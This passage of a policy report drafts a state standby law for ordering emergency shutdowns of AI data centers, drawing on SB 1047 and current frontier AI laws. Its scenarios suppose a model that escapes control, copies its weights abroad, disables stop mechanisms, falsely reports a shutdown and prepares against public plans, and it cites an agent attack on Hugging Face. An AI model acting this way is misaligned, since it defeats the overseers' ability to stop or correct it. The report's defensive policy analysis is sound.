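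A long ban in several large states would make foreign sites more attractive. That would be bad even for people who want to slow AI for safety reasons, because governors have no power to shut off electricity to a data center in Malaysia. But the effect on competition with China would depend on how much American capacity was lost. In Rystad Energy's longer-pause case, the United States would have about 4% less data center capacity at the end of 2029 than it otherwise would, and would make up most of the shortfall within a year.

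## What would a state standby law for AI emergencies contain?

A standby law gives officials powers they can use only after a defined event occurs. A good one for AI would let a named official order every company at a data center to stop within hours, and would require those companies to practice stopping beforehand. The order would expire quickly unless a court extended it. No state appears to have passed or introduced such a law by early December 2026, although legislatures handle thousands of bills a year and one could have gone unnoticed.

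The closest proposal is the shutdown power that Governor Newsom's panel recommended in November, which California's legislature would still have to enact. Some existing laws and failed bills contain other provisions that a drafter could use.

### What state AI laws require now

Three states have laws written for frontier AI developers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) in September 2025. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* was amended in March 2026 with the governor's signature and takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on July 6, 2026.

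The three laws share a template, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out. They cover general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and put the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Those developers must publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models, and regularly tell the state about catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Illinois is the first of the three to require an annual independent audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

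The example campus would cross the computing threshold of 10^26 operations about three days into its run. This assumes that each chip needs 2 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, and does 10^15 useful operations a second. With about 770 MW of computing hardware, the campus would have 385,000 chips.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 for disclosure statements; January 2028 for frameworks and audits |
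| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Normal deadline for a report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Highest civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
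| Can an official order a model to stop? | No | No | No |

New York and Illinois come closest to a stop order in their disclosure rules, which bar a large developer from developing or operating a frontier model without a current disclosure statement. But the penalty for breaking this rule is $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing. Over the 40 days left in the campus's run, that would total $40,000, which is about what the campus produces in two minutes if its output is worth $30 million a day. A developer that has filed its statement complies with the rule no matter what its model does.

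The definition of a reportable incident has a more serious gap. In all three laws, loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. On day 60 nobody at the example campus has been hurt, so if the developer could not tell whether the model had deceived anyone, it might argue that it did not have to report the problem.

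The disclosure statements would not help officials much in an emergency either. They list the developer's offices, its main owners and three people to contact, but not its data centers or the companies that run its turbines. Cities can't easily fill these gaps, because California blocks new local rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and Illinois bars local governments from regulating frontier models.

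### The shutdown duty in California's vetoed bill

California's legislature had gone further in 2024 with the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047), which would have required developers to build in the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before they began training a model. A full shutdown meant stopping the training and turning off the model and every version of it that the developer controlled, but not copies held by others.

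The bill put a similar duty on companies that operate large computing clusters, which would have needed a way to shut down any machines that a customer was using to train or run a model. The California State Assembly's analysis of an earlier version lists this among the bill's "know your customer" rules. News coverage usually mentioned only the developers, but Newsom's veto message, which the blogger thezvi reprinted with comments in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, also refers to companies that provide computing power. On the example campus, the operator's duty would matter more, because the developer has already lost control.

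SB 1047 required developers to be able to carry out a full shutdown, but it gave no official the power to order one. Each developer had to describe when it would carry one out, and then follow its own plan. The attorney general could sue over a violation and ask a court for an injunction. If the campus's developer had promised to stop after losing control and then kept going, the attorney general would have had a strong case. A vague promise would have weakened the case. The bill also banned using unreasonably dangerous models, but the ban did not apply to use solely for training or evaluation.

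The bill's definition of an incident was better suited to an emergency than the current ones. It covered a model acting without a user's request, the escape of a model's weights and the critical failure of technical controls whenever the event demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. The developer would have had 72 hours to report the incident.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He wrote that it could give people a "false sense of security" because it covered only large, expensive models and not smaller, specialized ones, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The law he signed a year later did not include SB 1047's shutdown duty.

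### Moratorium bills

Bills to pause data centers are more common than bills to shut down models, but they take effect immediately rather than only in an emergency. Maine's vetoed moratorium and Michigan's Senate Bills 1018 and 1019, for example, would stop construction without affecting data centers that are already running.

Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a national version in March 2026 that cites the danger of AI. The findings in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) quote the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the chance that AI will "wipe us out" at 10 to 20 percent. The bill would ban the construction and upgrading of AI data centers until Congress passed laws on product safety, workers, electricity bills and the environment. The moratorium would continue until one of those laws expressly ended it.

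Sanders's bill would also ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws, to keep developers from moving abroad. A state could not copy that ban. On the example campus, the bill would prevent the owner from adding chips on day 60, but the run would finish on the existing chips.

Its definition of an AI data center is still useful to state drafters. It covers any site used to develop or run AI models at scale, and any site above 20 MW that either can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or uses liquid cooling. An inspector could check the power and cooling without knowing what the computers were doing.

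### When the law would apply and who would decide

The standby law outlined below is this report's own sketch. It borrows from the laws and bills above, and its numbers are starting points that a legislature would want to test with engineers.

Officials need a trigger that works before anyone is hurt but that a governor can't use against a company merely for being unpopular. The law could require two written findings:

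- A frontier model in the state is outside effective human control. The developer or operator may have said so, or the model may have entered computers without permission, copied its own weights or disabled a means of stopping it.
- Waiting for an ordinary court hearing would create a substantial risk of death, serious injury or at least $500 million in damage.

The damage figure comes from SB 1047, while the three current laws use $1 billion. The July attack on Hugging Face would satisfy the first finding, because the agents broke into another company's systems. Lawyers could argue about whether it satisfies the second, and the legislature should specify in the law how officials should treat a serious attack that has not endangered anyone's life.

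Neither finding requires an electricity shortage or a fault in the data center's equipment. This would remove the main obstacle for utilities and grid operators, whose current powers to cut a customer's supply depend on such problems. General fear of next year's models would not trigger the law, so people who want to slow construction for that reason would still need an ordinary moratorium.

The governor would sign the order. If nobody could reach the governor within an hour, the head of the state's emergency management agency could issue an order lasting 24 hours. Incident reports in California and Illinois already go to the states' emergency agencies, so some staff there would know the companies. New York built its system around its financial regulator, so it would have to bring in its emergency officials.

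Governors and emergency managers also need technical advice. SB 1047 would have created a nine-member board that included experts in AI safety, weapons and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and would have barred members from having a financial interest in the companies they regulated. A standby law could keep a few such experts on call and require them to give written advice within two hours. The governor could reject the advice, but a judge would see it later.

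The statute should require the utility commission, the environmental agency and the utilities to carry out a valid order. In Texas, the governor asked for the 2026 pause by letter, and the commissioners might have been free to refuse. The statute should also protect utilities that obey from damages, because their lawyers would otherwise hesitate to disconnect a customer that had paid its bills.

### What the order could require

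The order would apply to the whole site and name every company involved. SB 1047 covered computing clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations a second, and the example campus, on the assumptions above, performs almost four times that many useful operations a second. A standby law could use this computing threshold and also count the site's total power load, including load served by on-site generation, as Pennsylvania's model tariff does. Once officials had identified a dangerous model at a large site, the order should also cover copies of that model at smaller sites in the state.

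To serve the order quickly, the state would need a confidential register of these sites. Each entry would list the owners of the land, chips and turbines, the suppliers of gas and electricity, and a person at each company who is on call at night and has the authority to act.

The governor could choose from five measures:

1. Disconnect the site from outside networks.
2. Stop the training run and turn off the model.
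3. Preserve logs and saved copies of the model, and send no copy elsewhere.
4. Shut down the hardware and cut its grid supply, turbines and backup generators.
5. Keep the computers off and leave all equipment in place until the order ends.

The law should tell the governor to use the mildest measures that would work in time. For example, if the operator could reliably isolate the model, other customers might continue to use part of the campus. SB 1047 would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure, which would matter if a hospital relied on software running at the same site.

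Cutting power quickly can destroy evidence. Saved copies on ordinary storage drives survive, but recent records held only in working memory are lost. The order could give the operator ten minutes to write those records to storage, unless the delay would let the model cause harm. Once the power is off, investigators could remove the drives and read them on isolated machines.

The fourth measure would stop the turbines from supplying 300 MW after the state cuts the 700 MW that comes from the grid. It also names backup generators, so the operator could not treat the state's power cut as a reason to start them.

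### Preparing before an emergency

A shutdown order is of little use if nobody knows how to carry it out, so the law should require both developers and operators to maintain the shutdown ability that SB 1047 described. It should also require a written plan for each large site, covering the order of steps, the staff needed and the effect on the grid.

The utility should be able to disconnect the site from the utility's own substation, outside the operator's fence, and the gas supplier should have a shutoff valve outside the fence too. The state could then stop both main energy supplies even if the operator locked the gates. The grid requirement has a precedent in Texas, which already requires utilities to have a procedure and equipment for disconnecting some new customers during shortages.

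Staff should be able to work the most important switches by hand, without using the network the model runs on. Otherwise, a model that controlled the building's software might block the command or falsely report a shutdown. Inspectors could check the shutdown on a separate electricity meter.

Regular drills would expose problems such as a missing key or an outdated phone number for a turbine company. Stopping the whole campus for two hours would cost about $2.5 million at $30 million a day. Most drills could test one building at a time during planned maintenance.

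The penalties should also be large enough to deter violations. For violations that caused harm or an imminent threat, SB 1047 capped developers' penalties at 10% of the cost of training the model for a first violation and 30% for later ones. By day 60 the campus would have used about $1.8 billion of computing, so a first penalty could reach $180 million. The bill capped the penalty for a cluster operator's first violation at only $50,000. A standby law should set operators' penalties as a percentage too, since they may be the only people able to shut down the machines.

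The state could make all of these duties a condition of permits for new sites. Existing sites would need time, perhaps a year, to install switches and valves. Their vested rights would not normally exempt them from a reasonable safety rule, but a legislature that demanded expensive work within days would risk a lawsuit.

### Time limits, judges and money

A first order would last 72 hours. The governor could extend it to 14 days in total with a new written finding. After that, only a judge could keep the site closed, for up to 30 days at a time. Texas's emergency statute, by contrast, lets the governor renew a declaration every 30 days without anyone else's approval. If the state closed the example campus for the full 14 days, the run would then resume and finish on day 114.

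The owner could demand a hearing within five days of the shutdown, the same period as in the mining law that the Supreme Court upheld in 1981. The state would have to prove both findings again with current evidence. A judge could let harmless work resume while keeping the dangerous model off, and could appoint an independent expert to check that the two were actually separated. The law should also limit how long the state can keep the site closed by appealing after the owner wins, because in some states an appeal automatically suspends the ruling.

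Compensation is the hardest part of the law to write. A 14-day closure of the campus would cost its users about $420 million at the assumed rate. The law could deny payment to a developer or operator that caused or hid the emergency, and offer fair payment to a chip owner or other customer that did neither. It could not take away anyone's right to compensation under the US Constitution, but a clear claims process would let the shutdown go ahead while the parties argued over compensation.

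The money could come from a fund that large developers pay into. New York and Illinois already charge them a share of the cost of running their AI laws, but these fees would cover only a tiny part of a claim like this. Insurance or a security deposit could cover more. For the 1,000-megawatt campus, a deposit large enough to cover a 14-day closure would be $420,000 per megawatt, more than eight times what Texas asked developers to post to stay in its first grid study.

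### Wording that could survive federal law

A standby law should state its safety purpose openly, since a claim about household electricity bills would look like a pretext. If Congress reserves AI safety regulation for the federal government, the state will need an exception for emergency orders.

For electricity, the order should cover only the site's retail service and its own power plant, and give the utility time to coordinate with the grid operator.

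SB 1047 contained a clause saying that it did not apply where federal law preempted it. A standby law would sensibly include the same clause, and one that preserves the rest of the law if a court strikes down one part. SB 1047 also excused developers where its requirements strictly conflicted with a federal contract. A standby law should have a narrower exception, because a developer could otherwise avoid a shutdown by signing a federal contract that promises uninterrupted service.

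### The campus, hour by hour

In the table's scenario, the standby law is in force in the campus's state and everyone has practiced the plan. On the morning of day 60, the developer discovers that it has lost control of the model. The developer reports the problem honestly but can't stop the run.

| Hours after discovery | What people do | Power reaching the campus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Site staff unplug the outside network links; the developer calls the state | 1,000 MW |
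| 1 | The emergency agency calls its experts and warns the utility, grid operator and turbine company | 1,000 MW |
| 2 | The experts question the developer's engineers and advise a shutdown | 1,000 MW |
| 3 | The governor signs the order and the agency sends it to every registered contact | 1,000 MW |
| 4 | The operator misses its one-hour deadline to stop the run, so the agency tells the power suppliers to act | 1,000 MW |
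| 5 | The utility and turbine company reduce supply in steps; staff lock the backup generators off | About 500 MW |
| 6 | The utility and turbine company finish the cut, and inspectors check the meters | None, apart from batteries for lighting and safety systems |
| 24 | Investigators begin examining the drives | None |
| 75 | The order ends, 72 hours after the governor signed it, unless the governor has extended it | Depends on the decision |
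| 120 | A judge has held a hearing if the owner demanded one at the time of the shutdown, or will hold it within hours | Depends on the ruling |

The run would advance by only a quarter of one percent during those six hours. But a fast network link could send a saved copy of the model to another site about every 21 minutes, or nearly 17 times in that period. If staff waited for the governor's signature before disconnecting the network, eight copies could be sent first. The law should therefore require the operator to disconnect the network as soon as it learns of the problem, without waiting for an order.

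A hostile operator would slow the shutdown. The utility could still cut 700 MW from its substation, and the gas supplier could close the valve to the turbines. On-site diesel generators might then run for a day or more on stored fuel, although few sites have enough of them to power every chip. Police would have to get the state's engineers inside to turn the generators off.

The process would take even longer if the developer said nothing and an employee called the state instead. Illinois protects certain employees who tell its emergency agency about a specific and substantial danger. A standby law could also let the state demand logs within six hours and let the governor treat a refusal as evidence. Even so, officials might spend a day or two establishing what had happened before they signed anything.

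### Objections

Developers may be less honest if an honest report can close a $30-million-a-day business. This seems the most serious objection, because the fast version of the plan depends on the developer reporting the emergency. The state could offer developers that report promptly lower penalties and a chance to stop the model themselves, and impose heavy penalties for concealment. Independent monitors and whistleblower protections would help too, but some companies would probably still delay reporting while they tried to fix the problem quietly.

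A governor might also abuse the power. A governor fighting with a company over taxes or politics could find an expert willing to call its model dangerous. The written findings and the early hearing should limit this, and a false finding would give the owner a strong claim, but a bad order could still last several days. A legislature that distrusts its governor could require a second signature, perhaps from the attorney general, though this would add some delay.

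Intruders who gained control of the shutdown switches at several large campuses could remove gigawatts of demand from the grid in seconds and perhaps cause a blackout. This is a good reason to rely on people at separate switches rather than one remote button in the state capital. There is also good reason to keep the site plans secret, since a capable model could read public ones and prepare for them. Manual switches would add perhaps an hour, but that seems acceptable if the network is already disconnected.

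Newsom's complaint about a false sense of security also applies to a standby law. Closing a campus will not stop a model that has already copied itself abroad, and smaller models may be dangerous without needing a campus. Still, the state could stop the known copy and give investigators access to records that might show where other copies went. Officials should describe the law to the public as a way to stop particular machines, because people who believed it could stop AI everywhere might neglect other precautions.

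Developers could also build in a state without such a law. The direct cost of drills and switches would be small compared with that of a multibillion-dollar campus, so that cost alone would probably drive away few projects. Investors may care more about the chance of an unexpected closure. States could reduce the incentive to move by adopting similar laws.

### Matching laws and interstate compacts

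States can cooperate most easily by each passing the same law, which requires no permission from Congress. California, New York and Illinois have nearly done this with their frontier AI laws. But those three states have none of the five largest working AI data centers, and none of the five that should be largest when complete. Standby laws in Tennessee, Indiana, Texas, Ohio and Georgia would cover the five largest working sites.

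Matching laws could also make it harder to move a dangerous run to another state. Indiana's law might let its emergency agency freeze any copy of a model in Indiana for 24 hours when Ohio's governor issues a valid order against that model, while the agency checks the evidence. Each state would still decide for itself whether to impose a longer shutdown, and Ohio could not order anyone to open a breaker in Indiana.

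Under the Constitution, states need the consent of Congress to enter an agreement or compact with each other. In *Virginia v. Tennessee* (1893), the Supreme Court said that consent is necessary only for agreements that increase the states' political power in a way that may interfere with federal supremacy.

States can usually pass separate but similar laws without forming a compact. In *Northeast Bancorp v. Board of Governors* (1985), the Supreme Court doubted that banking laws in Massachusetts and Connecticut amounted to one. The states had created no joint body, neither law depended on action by the other state, and each state could repeal its law at any time. A 24-hour freeze that depends on another state's order looks a little more like a compact, but a state that can repeal the rule and make its own decision gives up very little.

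States could probably create a joint body without Congress's consent if its powers were modest. In *United States Steel v. Multistate Tax Commission* (1978), the Supreme Court upheld a compact that Congress had not approved, which created a commission to help states tax multistate companies. Members could leave at any time and kept control of their own tax rules, and the commission had no powers that a state lacked. A shared team of AI experts that advised governors would probably pass the same test. States should seek consent for a commission that could close a data center over the objections of the host state's governor, or that members could not freely leave.

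Congressional consent could also make a compact federal law. Under *Cuyler v. Adams* (1981), this happens if Congress could legislate on the compact's subject. Depending on its wording, such a compact could protect state orders from many preemption arguments, and Congress could direct the Tennessee Valley Authority to obey those orders. But Congress could attach conditions or refuse, and the process could take years. States that want protection sooner would do better to pass matching laws first and ask for approval later.

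The Emergency Management Assistance Compact, which Congress approved in 1996 and every state has joined, lets states send people and equipment to a state whose governor has declared an emergency. It covers technological hazards as well as natural disasters, so a state without enough engineers to shut down a large data center campus could already ask its neighbors for help. Those engineers would still need a valid order from the state where the campus is, because the compact gives them no power over a private company.
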